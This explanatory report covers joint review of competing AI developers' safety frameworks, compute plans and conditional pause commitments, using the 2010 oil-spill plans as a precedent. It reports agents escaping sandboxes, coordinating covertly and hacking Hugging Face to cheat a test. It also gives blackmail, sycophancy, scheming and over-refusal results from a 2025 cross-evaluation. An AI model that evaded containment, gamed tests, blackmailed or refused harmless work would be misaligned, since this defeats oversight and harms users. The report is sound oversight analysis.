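# Joint review of competing AI developers' safety and capacity plans

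## What developers plan separately and what a joint review would look for

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. In late 2026 the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI; Chinese companies such as DeepSeek compete with them. Each company decides for itself how to test its models for danger, how much computing power to buy and when to train and release its next model, mostly without seeing what its competitors have decided. A joint review would compare several companies' plans and look for faults that can't be seen in any one plan.

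### The plans, and who can see them

The most visible plan is the safety framework, a developer's published policy on which model capabilities count as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. The levels at which a framework requires stronger safeguards or a halt are its capability thresholds. Some developers add a roadmap of safety work with target dates. A capacity plan covers the chips, data centres, electricity and money a developer will need, and when it will need them. The industry calls computing power "compute". A schedule sets when a training run starts and ends and when customers get the model. Within a company, these plans depend on one another. The release date determines how many weeks remain for safety testing, and a late delivery of chips can change both.

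At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, sixteen companies promised to tell the public how they assess and manage risk, except where publication would increase the risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. They also promised to share more detail with trusted parties such as their home governments. Each company decides when the exceptions to public disclosure apply, so its published framework contains only the parts of its safety plan that it was willing to disclose.

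Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, considers what the rule could mean for a training run that has not yet begun. The information listed includes the run's expected start and end dates, expected compute, training data, expected capabilities, the location and power source of the computing cluster, security measures, and the number of weeks evaluators will have. Belfield is fairly definite that a company can tell the public its security is good enough and give the details only to governments. Belfield does not settle how to balance disclosure against secrecy for dates and compute, because both would give rivals information about release dates and costs.

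This is a proposal, not a record of what companies hand over. Companies do have some legal duties to disclose information. Belfield points to the documentation that the EU's AI Act requires and to reporting rules under a 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Listed companies such as Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, also report their capital spending to shareholders, though outsiders cannot tell from a yearly total how many chips a company expects in a given month. Data centres are hard to hide once construction starts, and Belfield notes that satellite images often show gas turbines or a connection to a nearby power plant. Outsiders usually cannot see undelivered chip orders, the terms of power contracts, or the dates of future training runs and releases.

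### Faults that appear only between plans

Belfield suggests checking a single plan for internal consistency. Training time, compute, data and expected capability should be in rough proportion, because scaling laws (empirical rules that link a model's performance to the compute and data used to train it) tie them together. If a developer reports an enormous training run but predicts a modest model, somebody should ask why. A joint review would also check for consistency across companies' plans, and could find at least five kinds of fault.

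One thing a joint review would look for is wasteful duplication. If two developers each spend six months building a test of whether a model can help a novice grow a pathogen, and the tests turn out nearly the same, one of those efforts was probably wasted. But a second test, built independently, can also expose a mistake in the first, so a reviewer would have to find out whether the second test was useful as a check before advising anyone to stop.

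A double count is more serious. Three companies might each expect the same 500 megawatts from one power station, which could supply any one of them but not all three. Developers can also double-count people. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, is one of four outside evaluators that have signed agreements with OpenAI, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The law firm Holland & Knight also names METR as an example of the kind of organisation that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants frontier companies to bring in as embedded evaluators, meaning outside experts with continuing access close to an employee's. No single company's plan can show whether METR has enough staff to work with several companies at once.

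Double counts are one form of incompatibility. Plans are incompatible when each is coherent alone but they cannot all be carried out, or cannot all rest on true assumptions. Conditional commitments, which bind a developer only if its rivals also do something, can produce another form. If company A promises to delay a dangerous model if company B delays its own, and B makes the same promise about A, both keep their word if both delay or if neither does. If each instead promises to delay only after the other has done so, neither ever delays, although each can truthfully tell the public that it is willing to.

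Developers can also use the same term to mean different things. Two developers may both promise to test a model "before deployment", where one means before its own engineers start using the model and the other means before customers can buy it. Someone who read only one of the documents would not notice the difference.

An untested assumption that every developer shares is probably the hardest fault to see from inside one company. Developers test models' dangerous abilities in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers that should keep a model from reaching anything outside. If every safety plan assumes that sandboxes are secure, their agreement looks like confirmation even though nobody has checked.

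### Exchanging, reviewing and agreeing

Looking for these faults differs from exchanging plans or agreeing on a common one, though discussions of coordination often treat the three as the same thing. If company A tells company B that its next training run starts in March, they have exchanged information. If an outside reader goes through both companies' plans and reports that they rely on the same electrical substation, that is a review, and neither company needs to see the other's documents. If A commits to starting in March and B commits to waiting until June, they have made an agreement.

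A start date is competitively sensitive because it helps rivals align their conduct. Belfield argues that giving it to the public or a government should raise no competition concerns, unlike passing it privately to a few competitors. Holland & Knight warns that a court would view a joint promise to slow down very differently from joint spending on safety research by companies that still set their own timelines.

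In practice, a joint review reveals a little about developers' plans to their rivals. If a reviewer tells developer A only that its chip order conflicts with another developer's, A still learns something about a rival. A can still decide alone how to respond.

### The oil-spill plans of 2010

A good example of such a review comes from the oil industry. On 20 April 2010 a blowout at a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico wrecked the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, killed eleven workers and left the well pouring oil into the sea. In June a committee of the US House of Representatives asked BP, ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell for their oil-spill response plans, each more than 500 pages long. Little more than a week later, on 15 June, it questioned the heads of the companies or of their American businesses about what its staff had found. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Drilling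 Down on America's Energy Future* (2013) is the printed record of that hearing.

BP had written that if it could not shut off a blowout at the source, it would activate its response plan and "assemble a team of technical experts to respond to the situation". ExxonMobil's plan contained the same sentence with its own name in it. Henry Waxman, who chaired the committee, said that Chevron and ConocoPhillips had it too. In the printed record, Waxman says that Shell did not supply a well-control plan, but in his written statement, *Opening Statement of Rep. Henry A. Waxman* (Waxman, 2010), he says that it did. The written version is probably correct, since in both he immediately goes on to describe what Shell would do. Ed Markey, who chaired the subcommittee, said that the five plans were 90 percent identical but did not explain how anyone had measured this. The plans were alike because the same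 contractor, The Response Group, had written all five.

The plans also shared errors. Four of them covered the protection of walruses, which by Markey's account had not lived in the Gulf for 3 million years. ExxonMobil and ConocoPhillips both listed as a technical expert a Dr Lutz, who had died in 2005, four years before the plan was filed. Rex Tillerson, ExxonMobil's chief executive, admitted that both entries were embarrassing but said that Lutz's work was still important. James Mulva, ConocoPhillips's chief executive, also found the Lutz entry embarrassing but said that his company looked to the institution for support, not necessarily to the individual. The walrus passages suggest that nobody had checked the text against conditions in the Gulf, though they would not themselves cause a spill response to fail.

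The overlap in equipment and contractors matters more. This is what Waxman and Markey told the hearing about each plan:

| Company | Spill it claimed to be able to handle (barrels a day) | Walruses | Equipment from Marine Spill Response Corporation | Same contractor as BP for oil removal | Uses the 22,000 gallons of dispersant at Kiln, Mississippi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BP | 250,000 | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
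| ExxonMobil | Over 150,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chevron | Over 200,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shell | Over 200,000 | Not named | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ConocoPhillips | No figure given | Yes | Yes | Not named | Yes |

At the time of the hearing, BP's well was estimated to be leaking at most about 40,000 barrels a day. That was less than a fifth of what BP had claimed it could handle, yet oil was washing ashore. The other companies relied on the same means, so BP's failure was evidence about their plans too. Representative Bart Stupak pressed Tillerson on how ExxonMobil could deal with a spill four times as large using the same contractor. Tillerson conceded that when such spills happen "we are not well equipped to deal with them".

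Tillerson replied to the charge of copying that the industry shares its boats, booms and skimmers, so plans that call on the same resources will look the same. Ideally, he said, there would be one unified plan, since it does not matter whose well has failed. That seems partly right, because pooling equipment makes sense if only one company needs it at a time. But it does not help with two large spills at once, and in 2010 the pool was too small for one. Tillerson and Chevron's John Watson added that federal rules and guidelines had shaped much of the content, which means that a mistake can spread through a regulator's template as well as a contractor's.

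Joe Barton, the committee's senior Republican, was more sympathetic to the companies but accepted the criticism of the plans. He said the plans rested on a shared assumption that blowout preventers, the valves meant to seal a runaway well, were so reliable that pushing the button would always work.

The comparison took little effort and was possible without any exchange between the companies or any agreement. It also had advantages that a reader of AI developers' plans would lack. The oil companies had filed their plans under federal rules, a congressional committee could ask for them, and the documents held few secrets worth protecting from a rival. But the comparison came after the accident. On 25 June, the Office of Ed Markey (2010) announced a bill to make the companies update their plans, and *Waxman, Markey, Stupak Question Oil Companies on Spill Response Plans* (Office of Ed Markey,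 2010) records further letters to the four other companies three days later.

### Why the question became pressing in 2026

AI developers had an accident of their own in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit weaknesses in software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) got around the controls meant to isolate them, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were mostly trying to cheat on the test. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July, and that 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July.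 OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

Greenblatt's investigation, a joint effort by METR and Redwood Research, covered the agents' behaviour but not the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, so the main account of those safeguards is OpenAI's own. Even within this single company, nobody connected the evidence in time. OpenAI acknowledges in that account that one of its teams had seen agents using the message board in late May, but that the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know what this meant.

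OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and expected other developers' models to reach similar abilities soon. The London law firm Fladgate reports in its *AI Round-Up* (2026) that Google, Anthropic and Meta had also confirmed containment failures by the end of September. Fladgate does not say that the four companies had relied on a common assumption, and the failures may have had different causes. A reviewer could find out by reading the four companies' containment plans and incident reports together. Amodei's call in September for developers to slow down, which the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX endorsed, made coordination between rivals a practical matter.

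### Who reads both kinds of plan

Each arrangement that developers and governments have announced covers part of what a joint review would examine. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have signed an accord with the White House. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the milestones they set on 3 December. By the end of that month, the companies are to form internal teams and hire external auditors to monitor model safety. By 31 January 2027, they aim to have independent board committees review their compliance. The milestones cover model safety and internal controls, but not chips or electricity.

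ITPro reports that OpenAI's four evaluators get deep access, including to unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. That access covers only one company, and ITPro does not mention capacity plans. The UK's AI Security Institute has tested models from most of the major developers, but only with their consent. Fladgate reports that Anthropic chose not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 for testing before release. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also preparing a standards body without government oversight. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026), citing unnamed people, reports that the body is expected by the end of the year or early in 2027.

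None of these, as described so far, is a review of both safety and capacity plans across several developers, though a government office could already be comparing such plans in confidence.

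## Comparing safety frameworks and their conditions

Safety frameworks are the only plans outsiders can already compare, because developers publish them. METR has compared them since August 2024. Its December 2025 edition, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, covers twelve companies. METR copied out each policy's text on nine elements, such as capability thresholds and conditions for halting, and counted how many policies included each element.

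All twelve include safeguards for models in use, some form of oversight and a procedure for revising the policy. Eleven cover the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. Nine have capability thresholds, nine have conditions for halting deployment and nine set out when to run tests. Eight have conditions for halting development. Only seven include a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities in testing, so that a weak test doesn't make a dangerous model look harmless. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42 have all nine elements. xAI lacks conditions for halting development, full-ability testing and a timetable for tests.

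The count is a useful index, but it doesn't distinguish an unconditional promise to halt from one that depends on what a rival does. METR's edition also covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026 with one that treats halting very differently.

### Thresholds, safeguards and who decides

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). METR quotes the Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI frameworks as they stood in December 2025, and those companies may have revised them since.

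| Developer | Thresholds | Required safeguards | Conditions for halting | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Help with known chemical or biological weapons; help with novel ones; misaligned models in high-stakes settings; automated research | Its own plan for each threshold, plus stricter industry-wide recommendations that it does not promise to follow alone | Promises to delay in two situations, both defined by what competitors are doing; may pause at any other time | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes also the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
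| OpenAI | "High" and "Critical" levels in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | At High, safeguards before release and security controls during development; at Critical, safeguards during development too | At Critical, until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet that standard | Chief executive or a delegate, advised by a Safety Advisory Group; a board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it |
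| Google DeepMind (per METR) | "Critical Capability Levels" for misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment | Weight security and deployment safeguards | Conditions for both deployment and development | Has oversight provisions |
| Meta (per METR) | Moderate, high and critical risk, according to how far a model uniquely enables a threat | Weight security and deployment safeguards | Stops development if a model reaches critical risk and Meta cannot mitigate it | Has oversight provisions |
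| xAI (per METR) | Test scores, such as answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions | Weight security and deployment safeguards | Conditions for deployment only | Has oversight provisions |

xAI's thresholds are different in kind from the others. The other four developers ask what a model could help someone do. xAI's biology and chemistry threshold measures how often the model answers questions that it should refuse, so a very capable model can pass if it refuses reliably.

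Developers that watch for the same danger measure it differently. All but Meta and xAI have a threshold for AI that automates AI research, and Meta treats such automation as something that could strengthen other dangerous abilities. Models meet Anthropic's threshold if they could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to about five times the cost, or if automation plausibly doubles the pace of AI progress. OpenAI's Critical level requires a superhuman research agent, or a rate of progress, sustained for several months, that produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Google DeepMind's top level requires full automation of the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost.

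A threefold acceleration could therefore cross Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's speed test. However, OpenAI's framework requires more once its threshold is crossed. OpenAI would have to halt until it had specified adequate safeguards, while Anthropic would have to carry out a list of security, monitoring and testing projects but would not automatically have to stop. It's hard to call either framework stricter overall without knowing which threshold a model would reach first.

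The safeguards have more in common. Both companies screen requests and answers with software, limit who gets access, and have testers try to defeat the protections. Each company's own executives judge whether the protections are good enough. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations but cannot block a decision by delaying it. At Anthropic, if a decision rests largely on the argument that rivals' models already pose similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint some of the company's directors, must also approve it.

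California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but they choose their own thresholds. A reviewer would also need more than the main documents, because some rules are in other publications. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework for its legal duties in California and the EU. In November, it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that a model now has to pass a safety review before each new stage of research or deployment.

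### One model under five frameworks

OpenAI's Astra is a convenient test case because the company has published its view of what the model can do. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 1 September 2026) classed Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, the first OpenAI model at that level. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Suppose all five developers had trained a model with this ability.

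OpenAI's framework would require it to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August, when OpenAI could not yet rule out that Astra was Critical, it paused only the Astra work that fell short of its new security requirements. OpenAI released the model in September. This may be consistent with the framework, since the halt ends once OpenAI has specified safeguards it considers adequate. A reviewer would need to know when OpenAI specified them and what work on Astra had continued until then. OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but it was still rewriting the document two weeks before it classified Astra.

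None of Anthropic's four thresholds concerns cyberattacks. The older version 2.2 of its policy listed cyber operations as a capability to investigate but set no threshold for them. Under version 3.4, hacking ability alone would not trigger any duty for a model like Astra. The model could fall under the threshold for misaligned models if Anthropic relied on it heavily and gave it access to sensitive systems. Anthropic calls the policy only one part of its approach to safety, so it might well restrict the model under other rules.

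A model meets Google DeepMind's cyber threshold, as quoted in METR's comparison, if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". A model like Astra would probably qualify, but Google would have to estimate the harm as well as the ability. Meta's framework includes a scenario close to OpenAI's description of Astra, in which a model automatically finds and exploits flaws in popular, well-protected software that would take experts a month or more to find. Meta would have to stop development only if the model reached critical risk and Meta could not mitigate that risk.

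xAI relied on a basic refusal policy for cyber attacks, because outside assessments placed its models below a human professional. A model like Astra would remove that justification. The passage METR quotes commits xAI only to reassess the risk with future releases and to keep working on better controls.

The same model would create different duties for different developers. OpenAI would have to halt by default, Meta would have to halt if mitigation failed, and Anthropic would have no specific cyber duty. Even if their frameworks were worded identically, the developers might reach different decisions, since each tests and classifies its own models.

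### Clauses that depend on competitors

OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities without comparable protection. Before doing so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm the release and that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also publicly acknowledge the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. Separately, the Safety Advisory Group considers the risk that other companies' models already create when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient.

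These conditions are fairly demanding for one company, but they work less well if several companies adopt them. Suppose that OpenAI and a second developer with the same clause both protect their models at level 8 out of 10, and a third company releases a similar model at level 2. Each of the first two might conclude that dropping to level 3 would add little risk, because the third company's model is already available. Neither has to count the other's reduction. Someone who saw both calculations could check whether the two reductions together would still add little risk.

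Anthropic's original policy, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. Anthropic dropped that pledge in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. Its main reason was that if it stopped while careless developers carried on, the careless ones would set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports a second reason, which is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could trigger costly safeguards or a pause. OpenAI's framework creates the same incentive, although OpenAI did declare Astra Critical.

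Anthropic's supporters and critics disagree about how much changed. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by someone who had pushed for the rewrite, argues that the policy had always warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if rivals did not adopt similar ones. It concedes that the policy was easy to read as a binding promise and that Anthropic is responsible for that impression. A commenter on the LessWrong copy replies that the old text was clearly unconditional and that the change is therefore massive. The critic seems to have the stronger argument, because a company that keeps the right to amend a promise still has to amend it in public before breaking it, whereas a conditional promise can lapse without any amendment.

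The present policy has three commitments tied to competitors. They use the term "highly capable" for a model that crosses the automated-research threshold:

- If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends when it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
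- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, it will delay as needed until its own protections match or exceed theirs.
- If a competitor introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay.

Neither promise to delay covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, or a race in which Anthropic cannot tell how careful its competitors are. Yet Anthropic gives the danger of a careless rival as its reason for rewriting the policy. In its notes on version 3.1, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it considers this appropriate, so it may pause in these cases but is not required to.

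In a later essay, quoted in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), Anthropic's research institute wrote that the company would expect to "slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. The essay appeared before version 3.4 of the policy, but the changes listed for that version don't include this condition. The essay states an expectation, which is weaker than a commitment, and its condition also differs from those in the policy. It requires rivals to slow down or pause, whereas the policy's second commitment requires them to have strong safeguards.

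Thresholds can depend on rivals too. Meta asks whether its model would "uniquely" enable a threat, and Amazon asks whether a model gives more help than publicly available tools. If a rival has already released an equally dangerous model, either company might conclude that its own adds little. A fixed baseline prevents a rival's release from raising the threshold in this way. For its High threshold for biological and chemical threats, OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind uses a baseline without generative AI for its corresponding threshold, and Anthropic compares help with novel weapons against the best models of 2023.

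### Why willing developers may still not pause

Even if every developer published a clear condition for pausing, those conditions might not determine which developers pause. Suppose there are five developers. A will pause if at least one other does, B and C if at least two others do, and D if at least three others do. E will never pause. An outcome is stable if no developer wants to change its decision after seeing what the others have done.

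| Developer | Other pauses it requires | Others pausing if nobody pauses | Others pausing if A, B, C and D pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| D | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| E | Never pauses | 0 | 4 |

If nobody pauses, A, B, C and D all find their conditions unmet, so they carry on. If those four pause, each sees three others pausing, which is enough for all of them. Only these two outcomes are stable. If only A and B paused, for example, B would see one other pause and want to resume, while C would see two and want to join. If C joined before B resumed, D would follow and all four would pause. If B resumed first, A would be the only one still pausing and would resume too.

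The developers' promises are identical whether they all pause or nobody does, so nobody can tell from reading them which will happen. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked all developers to pause large training runs for six months. Felstead notes that none did, and argues that this was because none could be confident the others would follow. That explanation fits the outcome in which nobody pauses, but some developers may just not have wanted to stop.

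One developer has to pause first, and the outcome depends on which one does. If A, the most willing developer, paused unconditionally, nobody would follow, because B and C each need two others to pause. If B paused unconditionally, A would join, then C, then D. An unconditional pause by C or D would also bring in the other three. A's going first achieves the least because A would have followed any of the others anyway.

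The wording of the conditions also matters. If A, B, C and D each required every other developer to pause, E could block all of them, so it matters that Anthropic's phrase about developers "at or near the frontier" leaves open whether a company like E counts. A pause that others can't verify can also lead every developer to resume. If all four have paused but nobody else can confirm that C has stopped, D can confirm only two other pauses, so it resumes. B can then confirm only A's pause and resumes too, followed by C and then A.

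A joint review could ask each developer for its exact condition, which developers rarely publish as a number. It could find out whether "pause" means stopping training, deployment or both, and whether the developers are counting the same rivals. It might also find that a developer's promise could never take effect because its condition was impossible to meet. In this example, it could tell the four developers that their conditions are compatible and that B, C or D would have to move first. It could not make any of them move or lower their requirements, and it could not bring in E.

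Felstead describes a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett for prompting the first move. Developers would test their models for dangerous abilities, and any developer whose model failed a test would pause work on it. The other developers would be notified and would pause work on similar models while researchers investigated. Work would resume once the developers met agreed safety thresholds. In one version, each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Such a scheme would bring the developers' separate conditions close to an agreement, which raises the legal risk. According to Anthropic's essay, a credible pause requires rules for what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates.

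Developers sometimes pause training for their own reasons. OpenAI paused deployment-focused training for two weeks in August 2026, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports. After an agent got around its network restrictions on 20 September, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Neither pause depended on what rivals did. A rival could follow such a pause only if it heard about the pause in time and expected it to last.

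### Whether every plan assumes a lead

If several developers each based their plans on being ahead, they could not all be right. The published frameworks give little evidence that developers do this. Anthropic's first commitment applies only while the company has a significant lead, so it doesn't imply that Anthropic expects to stay ahead. Anthropic does write that it broadly expects to lead the industry in practices that reduce risk, but this is about safety, not capability. If OpenAI cites another developer's weak safeguards as a reason to relax its own, its clause commits it only to stay more protective than that developer. Developers may assume a lead in their private schedules or when they raise money, but the frameworks don't show that.

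A promise to delay that applies only when a developer has a clear lead has a different weakness. If all five developers adopted Anthropic's first commitment, it could bind at most one of them at a time, and none in a close race, so counting it as five promises to delay would be a mistake.

Delaying also shrinks the developer's lead. If Anthropic were six months ahead and regarded a three-month lead as significant, it could wait about three months before its duty to delay ended, assuming its rivals carried on. After OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over poor safety test results, the blogger thezvi suggested a less formal version in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, under which Anthropic would hold back new top models until about the end of the year unless OpenAI released an upgrade or someone else caught up.

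A joint review could show Anthropic whether it is ahead, since a rival's most advanced model may be unreleased. But this information could also shorten a pause. If Anthropic was delaying a model because it believed it had a lead, and a reviewer told it that a rival was only weeks behind, its duty to delay under this clause would end.

### Reasons to keep the frameworks different

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, gives a good reason to be cautious about responding to these differences by giving every developer the same framework. The science of AI risk is immature, and even pressure to follow voluntary standards could be ill-conceived if it comes too early. Karnofsky prefers companies to publish rough commitments, try them out and revise them quickly, much as they do with their products. On this view, critics should pay less attention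 to how rigorous a framework looks and more to how often the company revises it and whether it resolves the open questions it has listed.

Developers learn from one another's frameworks. OpenAI notes that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework informed its criteria for choosing which risks to track. Differences between frameworks can also make omissions easier to notice. Anthropic's policy stands out for having no cyber threshold because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have one. If all four had used a template without it, the omission would have been easy to miss, as the walruses in the oil companies' plans were.

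Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the smaller developer Cohere, argues that the leading developers' calls for stricter safety could help them keep their lead by letting them set the rules for everyone else. InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026) reports his argument alongside the news that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind are working together on a safety framework. Gomez has a commercial interest in making this argument, but a standard that only the largest companies could afford to meet would help them keep their lead whatever their motives. According to Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’*, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wants other companies to develop and share their own methods but also sees value in common standards on misalignment and monitoring.

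The case for variety is strongest for tests and safeguards, where nobody yet knows what works best. It is much weaker for terms such as "pause" and "significant lead", since developers learn nothing from using the same words to mean different things. Without adopting a common standard, developers could keep their own thresholds and each publish what their framework would require for the same described model, such as one with Astra's cyber abilities. This would reveal most of the mismatches in the cyber example before anyone trained the next such model.

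## Overlap in safety research and testing one another's models

When two developers work on the same safety problem, the second effort may waste money, or it may be the only check on the first. Suppose three developers each put a team on one problem, and each team has a 30 percent chance of solving it. If the teams work independently, the chance that all three fail is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34.3 percent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 65.7 percent. If they share a blind spot, so that they succeed or fail together, the chance is 30 percent, the same as with one team.

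If three independent teams each have a 30 percent chance of solving the problem they work on, they will solve 0.9 problems on average by working on three different ones. If they all work on the same problem, the average is 0.657, so spreading out is better if the problems matter equally. A second team on a problem raises the chance of solving it by 21 points and a third by 14.7, while a team that starts on a new problem raises the chance of solving that one by 30. The second team should therefore join the first only if their problem matters at least 1.4 times as much as the new one, and the third only if it matters about twice as much.

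The same calculation applies to safety tests if the 30 percent is the chance that a test catches a flaw. A second developer's test is worth running if it is likely to miss different flaws from the first. Two tests built from the same data and graded by the same software may look independent when they are not.

### What outsiders know about who works on what

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams, 2024) sorted the safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 by approach. It found some approaches that academics had explored but none of the three companies had published on. Such gaps are as useful to a reviewer as overlaps. But the paper leaves out more than two years of recent work and any research the companies chose not to publish.

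Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, write that companies do a significant share of the work on testing models for misalignment internally and publish it late or never. They think this limits how much developers learn from one another and lets blind spots develop.

Failed attempts are probably the most harmful thing to hide. Suppose the three teams all use an approach that has an even chance of being sound. If it is sound, each team has a 60 percent chance of success, and if it isn't, they all fail. Each team starts with a 30 percent chance, as before, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 46.8 percent. Once two teams have failed, the third team's chance drops to about 8 percent, because the failures suggest the approach is unsound. If the first two don't tell anyone, the third team's managers will keep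 funding the work because they think it has a 30 percent chance. In a joint review, reviewers could ask each developer what it has tried and given up, and developers could also tell one another through the Frontier Model Forum, their industry body.

### The 2025 exercise

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house safety tests on each other's released models, and both published their results on 27 August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies also ran the tests on their own models for comparison. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and both Claude models can reason, meaning they work through a problem in writing before they answer.

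Each company tested the other's models through its API, the interface that software developers pay to use, so the results apply to the models and not to products such as ChatGPT, which can add instructions and safety filters. Each company also relaxed some external filters that would have blocked the tests. Anthropic could not use tests that need access to a model's private reasoning, and it left out o3-pro because Anthropic's tools did not work with that model. The companies exchanged results before publication to catch misunderstandings.

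Most of Anthropic's results came from an automated auditor, a version of Claude Opus 4 that would not refuse to play its part, which invented the situations and acted as the user. Another copy of Claude scored the conversations, mostly without being told which model was being tested. The scores for harmful requests are averages over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. OpenAI (2025) used more conventional test sets to measure whether a model obeys its developer's instructions over a user's, whether it resists jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round its safety training), how often it invents facts, and whether it schemes, which here meant acting against instructions or lying about it afterwards.

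| Behaviour | Tester | Main result | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with harmful requests | Anthropic | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often gave detailed help, for example with drug recipes and attack plans; o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 were more careful | Filters outside the model might have stopped some of this |
| Refusing harmless requests | Anthropic | o3 in about 4% of conversations, Sonnet 4 in under 1% | The scenarios were extreme |
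| Sycophancy (excessive agreement and praise) | Anthropic | Every model except o3 struggled to some degree | An AI model did the scoring |
| Blackmail in staged scenarios | Anthropic | o3 in 9% of runs, o4-mini in 1% | Anthropic had to change the scenarios for these two models |
| Protecting a secret password | OpenAI | Perfect scores for Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 | The harder version separated the models slightly |
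| Resisting jailbreaks | OpenAI | Claude models scored a little below o3 and o4-mini | Grading errors explain most of the gap |
| Inventing facts | OpenAI | Claude models refused up to 70% of questions; o3 gave more right answers and more wrong ones | The models could not search the web |
| Scheming | OpenAI | Almost no difference between the companies across 13 scenarios, each run 100 times | OpenAI and Apollo Research had built almost all the scenarios around OpenAI's smaller models |

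The two companies' tests overlapped most on harmful requests, where the duplication worked as a check. Although the tests were quite different, both found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 easier to misuse than o3. But both companies relied on automated graders. When OpenAI read the answers, it found that its grader had often marked tactful refusals as failures, especially for Claude. A second automated grader could easily make the same mistake.

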